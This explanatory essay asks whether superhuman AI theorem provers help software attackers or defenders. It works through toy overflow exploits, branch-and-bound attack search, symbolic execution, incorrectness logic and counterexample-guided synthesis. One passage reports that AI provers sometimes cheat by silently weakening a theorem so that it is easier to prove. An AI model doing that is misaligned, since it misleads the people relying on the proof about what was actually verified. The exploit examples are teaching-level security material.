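# Does superhuman automated theorem proving favour attackers or defenders in software security?

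## What does proving theorems have to do with breaking into software?

Automated theorem proving is the use of computers to find mathematical proofs. For decades it was slow work for a few specialists, but during 2026 AI models began to write proofs longer than any human team had written, and to do it in days. This matters for software security because the claim that nobody can break into a program is a mathematical claim, which someone may be able to prove or refute. A strong prover could help defenders by showing that no attack of a particular kind works, and could also help attackers by leading them to an attack that does.

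### A gift-card program

Suppose a chain of cafés sells gift cards and runs a small program that lets customers move money to a friend's card. The program stores each balance in pence as a 16-bit number, which has room for whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, so a card can hold at most £327.67. A customer logs in, names the friend's card and types an amount *n*. Write *a* for the customer's balance and *b* for the friend's. The program has one rule:

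> If *n* ≤ *a*, subtract *n* from *a* and add *n* to *b*. Otherwise do nothing.

The café wants to be sure that customers cannot take money off other people's cards. A *specification* is a precise statement, in logic, of what a program must or must never do. The café's specification is that a transfer never leaves *b* lower than before. The program violates this when a customer types −1,000, which passes the check because it is less than any balance. Subtracting −1,000 then adds £10 to the customer's card, and adding −1,000 takes £10 off the friend's. The missing check for negative amounts is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a system that lets someone make it do what its owner meant to forbid. The typed amount is an *exploit*, an input or sequence of actions that uses the vulnerability.

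Tim Carstens and David Forscey describe real flaws in much the same way in Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*. Virtually all code contains defects, many of them harmless, and security fails when an attacker deliberately triggers one to leak data or take control. Programmers look for defects mainly by testing, but Carstens and Forscey point out that most testing can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none.

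Even the café's program has too many cases to test. Its *attack space*, the set of all inputs or action sequences that an attacker could try, includes 65,536 amounts. Each amount can be combined with 32,768 values of *a* and 32,768 values of *b*, which makes 2⁴⁶ cases, or about 70 trillion. A computer running a million tests a second would need a little over two years to try them all, or more than 140,000 years if the attacker may send two transfers in a row. Real programs have far larger attack spaces because they read whole files and long network conversations.

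### Security as a theorem

A proof can cover all those cases without trying them. Write *b′* for the friend's balance after the transfer. The café's program is secure, in the sense of its specification, if this statement is true:

> For every *a*, *b* and *n*: *b′* ≥ *b*.

Claims about larger programs have the same form: for every input, nothing forbidden happens. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. In the talk *Lean*, De Moura (2026), who designed the Lean proof system, described one such result as proved, rather than tested, for every possible input.

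A statement that begins "for every" is false if it fails in even one case, which mathematicians call a *counterexample*. When the statement is a security claim, the counterexample is an attack, provided the mathematics describes the real machine correctly. In the café example, *a* = 500, *b* = 2,000, *n* = −1,000 is a counterexample.

Suppose the programmer repairs the flaw by also requiring *n* > 0, and tries to prove the statement. If the program does nothing, *b′* = *b*. If it makes the transfer, *b′* = *b* + *n*, and the programmer has to show that this is greater than *b*. With 16-bit numbers, a positive *n* doesn't guarantee that, because *b* + *n* may exceed 32,767, and a number above the top of the range wraps round to the bottom. The programmer can use the failed step to find an example. If a friend with £320 on the card (32,000) receives £10 (1,000), the sum of 33,000 does not fit,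 so the machine stores 33,000 − 65,536 = −32,536. Someone could therefore put a friend £325.36 in debt by sending them £10. A tester using ordinary amounts could miss this for years. Adding the condition that *b* must be no more than 32,767 − *n* removes the problem, and the short proof then holds for all 70 trillion cases.

The programmer tried to prove the program safe and found an attack instead. An attacker could have done the same work in order to find one, ruling out the transfers that were provably harmless until only the harmful ones remained. The same search can therefore help both sides. If it ends in a proof, the defender has the assurance they wanted and the attacker knows to look elsewhere. If it ends in a counterexample, the defender can fix the program and the attacker can steal from the card, so much depends on who finds it first.

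A search can also end with neither a proof nor a counterexample. A false statement of this form always has a counterexample, but a true one need not have a proof that anyone can find. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher, recounts how Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and how Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed a few years later that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. Most useful programs are nowhere near those limits, but a prover that stops without an answer still hasn't shown whether the program is safe or broken.

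### Solvers, proof assistants and AI models

"Theorem prover" can mean several kinds of software. *Automatic solvers* take a formula and return an answer without human help. They date back to the Davis–Putnam algorithm of 1960, and engineers today mostly use SAT solvers, for formulas built from true-or-false variables, and SMT solvers, which also handle arithmetic. An SMT solver could easily check the café's program, and would produce a case like the £320 card or confirm that the repaired version has none. But solvers only work on restricted classes of problem, and on a hard problem they may run for days without showing whether an answer is close.

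With a *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person writes the proof and the software checks it. Proof assistants can express far more of mathematics than solvers can, but using them takes a lot of labour. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, while CompCert, a program that translates C code into instructions for the processor, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines.

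AI models now do much of that labour. A language model drafts a proof in Lean or Rocq, runs the proof assistant, reads the error message and tries again. In a case the essay reports first-hand, a researcher asked a model to prove one stage of CertiRocq, another compiler, correct, and had about 7,800 lines some 96 hours later. A comparable proof had taken the same researcher several months by hand. When the model got stuck, the researcher worked out the reasoning and explained it in ordinary language. By late 2026, "AI theorem prover" usually meant a model paired with a proof assistant in this way.

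### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Language models make mistakes, and some cheat. Their proofs are still useful because every proof assistant contains a *proof checker*, or kernel, a small program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules of logic. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, or how or why. Checking a proof is routine, even when finding it takes genius or six billion words of trial and error.

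Lean's developers note that a reader who doubts its checker can export a proof and run it through independent checkers written in Haskell, Scala or Rust, or write their own. Programmers have found flaws in proof checkers, including Lean's. For mathematicians, being able to check proofs this way eases what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". No researcher can personally verify every result they build on, so they rely on people and journals they know. A software customer could likewise check a proof that came with a program, without trusting the vendor or the vendor's AI.

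The checker does not check whether the theorem is the one its user wanted. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard states it in two lines of Lean that look right but are wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The proof assistant accepts them as a well-formed statement, though no valid proof can exist. The café's programmer made much the same mistake, forgetting which numbers the rule allowed.

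The danger with AI provers is that they may prove a theorem that is true but weaker than it looks. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes silently weaken a statement to make it easier to prove. Buzzard reports that OpenAI released about 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026, and that the code for around 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One remedy is Comparator, a program that the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* present as a judge for Lean proofs. A person writes the statement and leaves blanks where the proof should go, the prover fills them in, and Comparator checks the result against the original. In the slides' toy example, the challenge is to name a number larger than 37 and prove that it is larger, and the sample answer is 38. Somebody still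 has to read the statement, but they can skip the proof, however long it is.

### What "superhuman" means

A superhuman prover finds proofs faster than any team of people could, and finds longer and harder ones. Fermat's Last Theorem is a good measure, partly because it has the form of a security claim. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) describes the version that Lean checked as a "for every" statement about four numbers, with zero excluded. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. To *formalise* such a proof is to rewrite it so that a proof assistant can check every step, including the ones that human readers fill in for themselves. Buzzard had £1 million and five years for his formalisation project, and he promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

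In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had formalised the whole proof in 11 days. Dozens of copies worked together and produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The finished proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and it assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. The only mathematical input from humans was an occasional remark about what to do next. Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code himself on a machine with 96 processor cores, and that it passed when he ran Comparator on it.

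People have built nothing as large as the AI's 13-million-line Fermat proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, at 2.5 million lines from more than 700 contributors. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how tightly spheres can pack, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. At that pace, 13 million lines would take about 520 work-years. This comparison overstates the AI's output because its proofs tend to be padded. Hales mentions a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. If the Fermat proof could shrink as much, it would still take people about 200 work-years to write at the Kepler pace.

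Early on, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded only after the team moved them to a platform that tracked which theorems depended on which. The record for length was broken in under two months, when Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups on 26 October (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). The theorem's original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages of journal articles. The Lean version took 24 days and runs to 43.1 million lines. The team had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record, in arguments that specialists had relied on for decades. A prover that finds gaps like those in mathematics might be expected to find them in code.

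Both projects started from proofs that people already had. Buzzard says the Fermat formalisation tells mathematicians "essentially nothing" new about the theorem. The evidence on difficulty comes from two other results. In September, OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and included a Lean proof. In November, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026), the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

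Skill at mathematics may not carry over to software, where proofs are often shallow, enormous and full of special cases. Still, *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* names formal verification and cryptography among the fields that such AI might change most. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports some of the first large results, proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The work also exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*.

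### What the balance is a balance of

The phrase "offence-defence balance" comes from the study of war. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, traces it to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who proposed it in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to fight. The defender usually has the advantage on land, and an old rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. Many people believe the attacker has the advantage in computer security, but there is no consensus.

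Lohn also shows that the phrase can refer to money, the extent of the damage, the leverage a small country gains by threatening a large one, or inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. For theorem provers, the most useful sense is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing it. A prover directly affects both costs because it makes searching cheaper. Absolute costs are hard to establish (Lohn cites estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million), so it is easier to argue about which way the ratio moves.

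Some invented prices show how the ratio could move. Suppose finding the £320 flaw by hand costs a thief £2,000 in time, which is more than the cards are worth, but a prover could find it for £50. If the café runs the prover first and fixes the program, that attack no longer works. If only the thief runs it, the attack costs £50 and is now worth making. Cheaper proof helps whoever applies it to the right program first, and if it cuts both sides' costs by the same factor, the ratio stays the same.

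People who argue over which side gains are often answering different questions. One is who gains in principle, once both sides have the same prover and all the time they need to use it. Another is who gains today, which depends on who has access to the best models and on how little of the world's software has a proof. A third is who gains during the transition between the two. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* predicts overlapping phases, beginning with one in which AI makes vulnerabilities easier to find for attackers and defenders alike. The answers can differ without contradiction, since the café may have a flawless proof of its repaired program while half its branches still run the old one.

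## How could a prover help an attacker search many attacks at once?

An attacker looking for one working input among billions can try them one at a time, or prove that a large block of them is harmless and skip it. In 2024 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a good theorem prover would make skipping practical. The attacker would use the prover to check a subset of the attack space, discard the subset if the prover shows that nothing in it works, and narrow the search to what remains. Omohundro also argues that defenders could use the same method to search for a design that no attack breaks.

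A year earlier, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had made a stronger claim about the danger in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They wrote that malicious AIs with human-level abilities or better will very likely find and exploit the vulnerabilities where no mathematical proof of safety exists. The search argument supports a weaker claim, because a program without a proof may have no vulnerability to find, and a prover speeds up the search only under certain conditions.

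### Splitting and discarding

The method is called *branch and bound*: a search that splits a set of candidates, discards every part proved to hold no solution, and splits the rest again. For attacks it works like this:

1. Treat the whole attack space as one region.
2. Ask the prover to show that no attack in the region works.
3. If it finds a proof, discard the region.
4. If it finds none in the time allowed, split the region in two and put both halves on a list.
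5. Take the most promising region from the list and return to step 2. If the region is small, run the attacks in it instead.

The search stops when an attack works or the list is empty. If the list is empty, the attacker has proved the program secure, at least against the attacks in that space.

The "bound" in the name is a cautious estimate of what could happen anywhere in a region. Engineers use such estimates to check neural networks, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a simple version. The algorithm uses interval arithmetic, which computes the lowest and highest number each step of the calculation could produce. If those limits are too loose to give an answer, the algorithm halves the range of inputs and tries again, because smaller ranges give tighter limits.

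### A buffer with eight bad lengths

Suppose a program stores each incoming message in a *buffer*, a reserved stretch of memory, with room for 1,024 bytes. Every message starts with a 32-bit number *n*, which gives the length of the text that follows. The programmer wants to keep 8 bytes spare and writes this rule:

> If *n* + 8 ≤ 1,024, copy *n* bytes into the buffer. Otherwise reject the message.

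The computer also works out *n* + 8 in 32 bits, where the largest possible number is 4,294,967,295. A larger sum wraps round, as with the £320 gift card, but this time it restarts from zero. If *n* is 4,294,967,290, the sum comes out as 2 and the check passes. The program then tries to copy four billion bytes into a space for 1,024 and overwrites whatever lies beyond the buffer, which is a classic way for an attacker to take control. Only the 8 largest values of *n* have this effect.

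An attacker who picks lengths at random has 8 chances in 2³² each time, and so needs 2²⁹ tries on average, or about 537 million. An attacker with a prover can halve the range and prove the lower half harmless, over and over:

| Proof | Values of *n* proved harmless | Values left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 2 | 2,147,483,648 to 3,221,225,471 | 1,073,741,824 |
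| 3 | 3,221,225,472 to 3,758,096,383 | 536,870,912 |
| … | … | … |
| 29 | 4,294,967,280 to 4,294,967,287 | 8 |

Every proof uses the same argument. If *n* is below 4,294,967,288, then *n* + 8 does not wrap, so the program copies the text only when *n* is 1,016 or less. After 29 proofs the attacker has 8 values left, all of which work.

Each extra bit in the length doubles the number of tries random guessing needs but adds only one proof to halving. If the length had 64 bits, random guessing would need 2⁶¹ tries, or about 73,000 years at a million a second, while halving would need 61 proofs.

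An attacker could break this particular program without 29 proofs. *Fuzzing* means running a program on very many generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. Real fuzzers try extreme values first, so one would send 4,294,967,295 almost at once and crash the program. A good prover could also rule out every value below 4,294,967,288 with a single argument. Halving does better than the fuzzer when the bad values are somewhere unremarkable in the middle of the range, because it still needs only about 30 successful proofs.

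### When proofs cost less than tests

Pruning saves time if the proofs take less time than the tests they replace. In the buffer example, 29 proofs replace 537 million tests, so the attacker saves time if the average proof takes less time than about 18.5 million tests, or 18.5 seconds at a million tests a second. An automatic solver would need a tiny fraction of that for such simple arithmetic. But random guessing would take only nine minutes in all, so an AI model that spent ten minutes on its first proof would be slower than guessing.

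Later proofs help less than early ones because fewer values remain to discard. Suppose a proof takes as much effort as 1,000 tests. The attacker does best to stop after 19 proofs, when 8,192 values remain, and guess among those, which takes about 1,000 tries on average. The whole search then takes about as much effort as 20,000 tests, compared with 29,000 if the attacker uses only proofs.

Software testers face a similar choice. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) models it by assuming that a random test takes 1 unit of time and a systematic one takes *c* units. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, also by Böhme and Paul, points out that the extra time is spent analysing the program, which random testing doesn't do. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the tester wants 90% confidence in the program, systematic testing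 is faster only if each of its tests takes less than 41 milliseconds. On a large enough program, random testing is always faster. This doesn't necessarily count against provers, because an attacker has a different goal from the tester. Someone who wants 90% confidence in a program might ignore a fault that affects 8 inputs in four billion, but an attacker would want to find it.

Harmless regions must also have short proofs. "*n* + 8 does not wrap" is a short argument that covers billions of values. Suppose instead that the program failed only when a scrambling function such as SHA-256 turned *n* into a number ending in 29 binary zeros. About 8 values of *n* would still cause a failure, but they would be scattered with no visible pattern. As far as anyone knows, the prover would have to scramble every value in a block of two billion to show that the block contained none of them, so the proof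 would take as much computation as the tests.

The search can still work when the failing values are scattered, if they follow a pattern and the attacker splits the range to fit it. Suppose a program fails whenever the last 16 binary digits of *n* are all ones. Every run of 65,536 consecutive numbers contains such a value, so an attacker who repeatedly halves the range can discard nothing in the first 16 rounds. An attacker who first splits the numbers into odd and even can discard the even half immediately. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the same effect in checking neural networks, where a good splitting rule can greatly reduce the number of branches and a poor one often leads to an exhaustive search.

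A proof method can also be too coarse to discard a region that is harmless. *BEACON* (Huang, Guo and colleagues) gives an example from fuzzing, in which the program reaches the line of interest only if a number *w* ends up greater than 10. On one route the program subtracts 15 from *w*, and on the other it replaces *w* with 15 − *w*. So *w* has to start above 25 or below 5, and a fuzzer can abandon any run in which it starts between 5 and 25. But an analysis that saves computation by keeping a single interval for each variable has to merge "below 5" and "above 25" into "anything", so it discards nothing. Keeping both intervals solves this, but in a large program the intervals would multiply at every fork. BEACON therefore keeps them separate up to a limit, then merges those that can be combined with the least loss of information.

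BEACON shows that pruning can speed up fuzzing on real code. It is a *directed* fuzzer, which tries to reach a line of the program chosen by the user. With AFLGo, an earlier directed fuzzer, more than 95% of the inputs in 24-hour experiments could not reach the target. BEACON cut off about 83% of the paths it ran, all guaranteed not to lead to the target, and reproduced known vulnerabilities 11.5 times as fast on average as existing directed fuzzers.

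More thorough pruning is not always better, though. *One Fuzz Doesn't Fit All* (2022) presents SieveFuzz, which uses a lightweight check to stop any run once it can no longer reach the target. Over nine benchmarks, it triggered bugs 117% faster on average than AFLGo, BEACON and a leading undirected fuzzer. A fast prover that discards only the obvious dead ends may be more useful to an attacker than a slow one that can discard almost everything. SieveFuzz and BEACON also both need a target, which an attacker looking for an unknown flaw doesn't have yet.

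### Branch and bound against neural networks

In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a procedure close to Omohundro's to attack image classifiers, the neural networks that label pictures. They searched for tiny changes to a picture that make the network mislabel it.

Each neuron in these networks is either on or off. Once the program has fixed the state of every neuron, a solver can settle the remaining linear problem exactly. With *N* neurons there are 2ᴺ combinations, so the program fixes a few neurons at a time and calculates a bound that holds however the others are set. If the bound rules out an attack, the program discards the whole group of combinations that share those fixed states. Otherwise it fixes more neurons, starting with the groups whose bounds look worst for the network.

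On the six networks where Zhang and colleagues ran this branch and bound search, ordinary attacks had already fooled the classifier on 13,430 pictures. Another 3,200 were hard cases, which the ordinary attacks couldn't break and a strong verifier couldn't prove safe. Branch and bound broke 88 of these, compared with 56 for a general-purpose solver, but this added less than 1% to the total. It averaged between about half a minute and three minutes per success, while many ordinary attacks take seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest running the simpler attacks first and using branch and bound on what is left.

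### Solving for a bad input

Security researchers have long used a related method, *symbolic execution*, on ordinary software. It runs a program on unknowns instead of particular values and solves for values that lead to a bad state. At each branch, the tool records what must be true of the input for the program to take that branch. *Benchmarking Symbolic Execution Using Constraint Problems* (2020) calls the collected requirements the path condition. A solver can then check whether any input meets them.

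In the buffer program, the path that copies the text requires only that *n* + 8, calculated in 32 bits, is at most 1,024. To look for an overflow, the tool adds the requirement that *n* is greater than 1,024. The solver returns a value such as 4,294,967,290, which gives the attacker an exploit after one question. If the programmer changes the check to *n* ≤ 1,016, no number meets both requirements, and the same question yields a proof that the path is safe for every input that takes it.

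So symbolic execution also discards regions, but it divides the inputs by the path they take through the code, whereas the attacker in the table divided them by size. All but 1,025 of the 4.3 billion possible lengths lead to the same rejection. A random tester would keep sending those lengths, while a symbolic tool considers their shared path once.

The tool may have too many paths to follow. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) explains that it can drop a path whose requirements contradict each other, such as a number that must be both at most 0 and greater than 1. It still has to follow the rest, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of forks. Thirty independent forks give more than a billion paths. A loop can give infinitely many if the input determines how often it repeats.

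Solving the path conditions is also slow, and *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) describes it as still the main bottleneck. One remedy is *concolic* execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic"), in which the tool runs the program on an actual input and records the path condition as it goes. It doesn't need the solver to check that the path is possible, because the program has just taken it. The tool can then reverse one of the recorded choices and solve for an input that makes the program go the other way.

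A superhuman prover could help most with loops. Suppose a program copies a message into a buffer one byte at a time and checks before each byte that there is still room. A symbolic tool that treats every possible message length as a separate path never finishes. A prover could show that the write position starts inside the buffer and that each pass keeps it there. A statement like this, which stays true however many times the loop runs, is called an *invariant*, and proving it lets an attacker rule out infinitely many paths at once. Finding invariants takes ingenuity, and AI provers might be much better at it than today's solvers.

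### Proving that a bug is real

Discarding a region means proving that nothing in it works. Peter O'Hearn developed *incorrectness logic* for the opposite task, proving that a program really can reach a bad state. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, set it beside the traditional logic of program correctness, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. Both describe a program *c* by what holds before it runs, *P*, and what holds afterwards, *Q*:

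- Hoare's {*P*} *c* {*Q*} means that every state the program can reach from *P* satisfies *Q*.
- O'Hearn's [*P*] *c* [*Q*] means that the program can reach every state in *Q* from some state in *P*.

If the buffer program can start with any *n*, the result "overflow, with *n* at least 4,294,967,288" is correct in O'Hearn's logic, because every one of those values causes an overflow. "Overflow, with *n* greater than 1,024" would be wrong, because 2,000 fits that description and the program rejects it. "Overflow, with *n* equal to 4,294,967,290" is also correct, and it gives an attacker the one value they need, although it leaves out the other seven that cause an overflow.

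Proving a program correct requires covering every path, though the proof can forget details along the way. To prove a bug, someone has to keep track of the details but can ignore as many paths as they like, which makes some proofs much easier. For example, they don't need a loop invariant if two passes through the loop are enough to reach the error. An attacker's prover would therefore use Hoare's kind of reasoning to rule out harmless regions and O'Hearn's to confirm a flaw in what remains.

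An attacker often knows the result they want and needs an input that produces it. O'Hearn's original logic does not generally allow proofs that work backwards from a result, but *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning* (2025) extends it to allow them.

A proved bug may still be useless to an attacker. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a small function that writes a number to whatever memory address it receives. A tool can prove that the function crashes if the address is empty, but the crash never happens if the rest of the program never passes it an empty address. The paper calls such errors *latent*. Its tool, Pulse-X, mostly reports *manifest* errors, which do not depend on how the rest of the program calls the function. Even a manifest error may sit in code that never runs, so an attacker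 also has to find a way to reach it from outside the program.

### Why an attacker can do without the proof

An obvious objection is that an attacker doesn't need a proof that an exploit works, because they can just run it. For example, anyone can send the buffer program a length of 4,294,967,290 and watch it fail. A defender who claims that no attack works can't test that claim this way, so they need a proof or something close to one.

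The objection looks weakest for *concurrency* bugs, which appear only when two parts of a program act in an unlucky order. In *Mizzle*, Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026) describe a faulty shared list. Two parts of the program each add an item and then take one off. If both read the empty list before either writes to it, one item overwrites the other, and the last part to take an item finds the list empty. On their test machine, triggering the failure often took more than a thousand runs. A developer who ran the program a few times could reasonably conclude that the bug report was wrong.

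Mizzle is an incorrectness logic for such programs. An AI model picks the unlucky order and writes a proof that this order leads to the error, and the Rocq proof assistant checks the proof. In the tests, Claude Opus 5.5 proved every planted bug in all three attempts, at an average cost of $0.43 for one class of bug and $0.71 for the other. The programs had at most 62 lines and the model knew in advance that each contained a bug, so these costs cover only the proof. When Moine and colleagues ran a standard bug detector 100 times on each of the 34 programs with the cheaper class of bug, it missed the bug in three of them.

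Even so, the proof is more useful to a developer than to an attacker. Moine and colleagues built Mizzle because developers receive so many false bug reports from AI models, and a developer who receives a checked proof knows that the bug is worth investigating. An attacker has nobody else to convince and can run a copy of the faulty program ten thousand times overnight, needing only one failure to confirm the bug.

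An attacker can't always rehearse like this, because the program may run only on the victim's servers, where a failed attempt could alert the victim. A proof made in advance would be useful then, but the attacker would need to know the code, and the proof would hold only if the mathematical model matched the real machine. Only a successful run on the real system would confirm that the attack works. Le and colleagues' theory, for example, rules out false alarms under its own assumptions, but in practice they still met some, all caused by code that the theory did not cover.

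So the prover helps an attacker only with the search, and even there the attacker doesn't need strict proof. An attacker who wrongly discards a region misses an exploit but may find others elsewhere, whereas a defender who makes the same mistake leaves a vulnerability in place. Attackers can therefore skip regions that merely look unpromising, which often takes much less effort than proving them harmless.

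Zhang and colleagues' experiments on neural networks suggest how much this freedom can matter. On one network, a search that chose regions at random found attacks in 4 of the 616 hard cases, and a search guided by proved bounds found them in 6. Adding a search around near misses, which does not try to rule anything out, raised the number to 31. On a smaller network, the bounds helped more, raising the number from 8 to 16, and the near-miss search raised it to 20. An attacker's prover is therefore worth paying for only if it outperforms good guesswork as well as random testing.

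## How could a prover help a defender find a design that no attack breaks?

An attacker usually faces a program that someone else has finished, and needs one input that breaks it. A defender who is still designing the program can change it, but the final version has to withstand every input. Write *B*(*a*, *d*) for "attack *a* breaks design *d*". For a fixed *d*, the attacker wants to find the attack that this statement promises:

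> There is an *a* such that *B*(*a*, *d*).

The defender wants to find the design that this one promises:

> There is a *d* such that, for every *a*, not *B*(*a*, *d*).

The second task looks much harder because it is a search over designs and attacks together. The buffer program from earlier reads a 32-bit length *n* and copies that many bytes into a 1,024-byte space, 8 bytes of which must stay free. An attacker has 2³² lengths to try, which takes 72 minutes at a million a second. If the defender wants a check of the form "*n* ≤ *k*", where *k* is also a 32-bit number, there are 2³² possible checks, and each must handle 2³² lengths correctly. Trying every pair at the same rate would take about 585,000 years.

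The extra "for every" matters in more realistic cases too. *Sciduction* (2012) gives the example of small loop-free programs that work on fixed-size numbers. A SAT solver can check whether one such program is correct. Finding a correct one involves two layers of quantifiers, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder in general.

The defender needs one design that withstands all the attacks at once. A company that patches each flaw after someone exploits it achieves only the much weaker result that for every attack there is some design that stops it. For example, the café's programmer stopped customers from typing −1,000 by requiring positive amounts, but the program could still put a friend with £320 into debt.

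### Two reasons for optimism

Omohundro has given two reasons why the defender's search may be easier than it looks. The first, from the same 2024 argument as the attacker's branch and bound search, is that the defender can search for designs and attacks together, because an attack eliminates a whole family of designs and a proof covers a whole family of attacks.

The buffer program shows how large these families can be. The length 4,294,967,290, which got past the original check, also gets past every other check of the form "*n* + *c* ≤ 1,024" with *c* from 6 to 1,030, because the sum wraps round to a number from 0 to 1,024. This one attack therefore rules out 1,025 designs. A single proof can also cover many possible attacks, as when the attacker's first proof in the halving search covered more than two billion lengths.

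The second reason is that the defender can choose a program with the proof in mind. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is often better to create code and its proof together than to write the code first and look for a proof afterwards. Good programmers already have some argument for why their code works. They split a large program into parts and convince themselves that each part is right, and then that the parts fit together.

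Splitting a proof into separate parts can save a lot of work. If a prover had two options at every step and searched blindly, it might have to check up to 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion, to find a 40-step proof. Two separate 20-step proofs would require at most about two million. Provers don't search blindly, so the real saving is smaller. A defender can design a program so that its proof splits easily, while someone analysing an existing program has to work with the structure it already has. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI systems to build large libraries of subroutines with proofs attached, which later programs could use without anyone proving the subroutines again.

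### Learning from failed designs

Computer scientists already have a method for searching through designs and attacks together, called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) traces it to program sketching, in which a programmer writes part of a program and the computer fills in the rest. One piece of software, the synthesiser, proposes designs, and another, the verifier, tries to break them:

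1. Start with an empty list of test cases.
2. Ask the synthesiser for a design that handles every case on the list correctly. If there is none, stop, because no design in the family meets the specification.
3. Ask the verifier for a case that this design gets wrong. If it proves that there is none, stop, because the design is correct.
4. Otherwise, add the new case to the list and return to step 2.

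The loop divides the defender's problem between two pieces of software. The synthesiser only has to satisfy a finite list, and the verifier only has to examine one fixed design. Step 3 is the attacker's task, so any tool that makes attacks easier to find also speeds up this loop.

For the buffer program, the specification is that the program must reject every length above 1,016 and accept every length up to 1,016. Without the second half, the synthesiser could propose a program that rejects everything, which is perfectly secure and useless. Suppose that the wrap-around attack has persuaded the programmer to drop the addition and look for a check of the form "*n* ≤ *k*". If the synthesiser always tries a value near the middle of those that remain, the search might go like this:

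| Round | *k* tried | Case that goes wrong | Values of *k* left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,147,483,647 | accepts 5,000 | 0 to 4,999 |
| 2 | 2,500 | accepts 1,800 | 0 to 1,799 |
| 3 | 900 | rejects 1,000 | 1,000 to 1,799 |
| 4 | 1,400 | accepts 1,017 | 1,000 to 1,016 |
| 5 | 1,008 | rejects 1,016 | 1,016 |
| 6 | 1,016 | none | 1,016 |

Any check that accepts 5,000 is wrong, so the first case eliminates every *k* from 5,000 upwards, which is more than four billion designs. After five cases only one design is left, and the verifier proves this theorem about it:

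> For every *n* from 0 to 2³² − 1, the program copies the message if and only if *n* ≤ 1,016.

One theorem covers all 4.3 billion lengths, and its proof is very short. The new check does no arithmetic on *n*, so nothing can wrap round, and a message of at most 1,016 bytes leaves at least 8 bytes spare. A careful programmer would have written "*n* ≤ 1,016" in the first place, but the loop is more useful when a program has dozens of such choices that affect each other.

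The search isn't always this quick. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains that the loop must end if the number of candidates is finite, because every round excludes at least one. But a round may exclude only one. Suppose every design has a four-digit service code built into it, and attackers can type any code. Typing 1234 defeats only the design whose code is 1234, so the loop could go through all 10,000 designs before it ended. A good theorem prover could eliminate them all in one step by proving that whichever code the designer picks, an attacker who types it gets in.

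According to *Sciduction*, the loop works best when checking a design is much easier than finding one. It works poorly when the specification is vague, when there is no good model of the program's environment, or when checks are too slow to run hundreds of times. A superhuman prover would help with slow checks, but somebody would still have to specify precisely what the program should do.

A defender can also run the loop with a weaker verifier, such as a fuzzer, that finds counterexamples but cannot prove that there are none. The designs still improve, but a more determined attacker may break the final one with an attack that the search missed.

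### Programs that nobody can check

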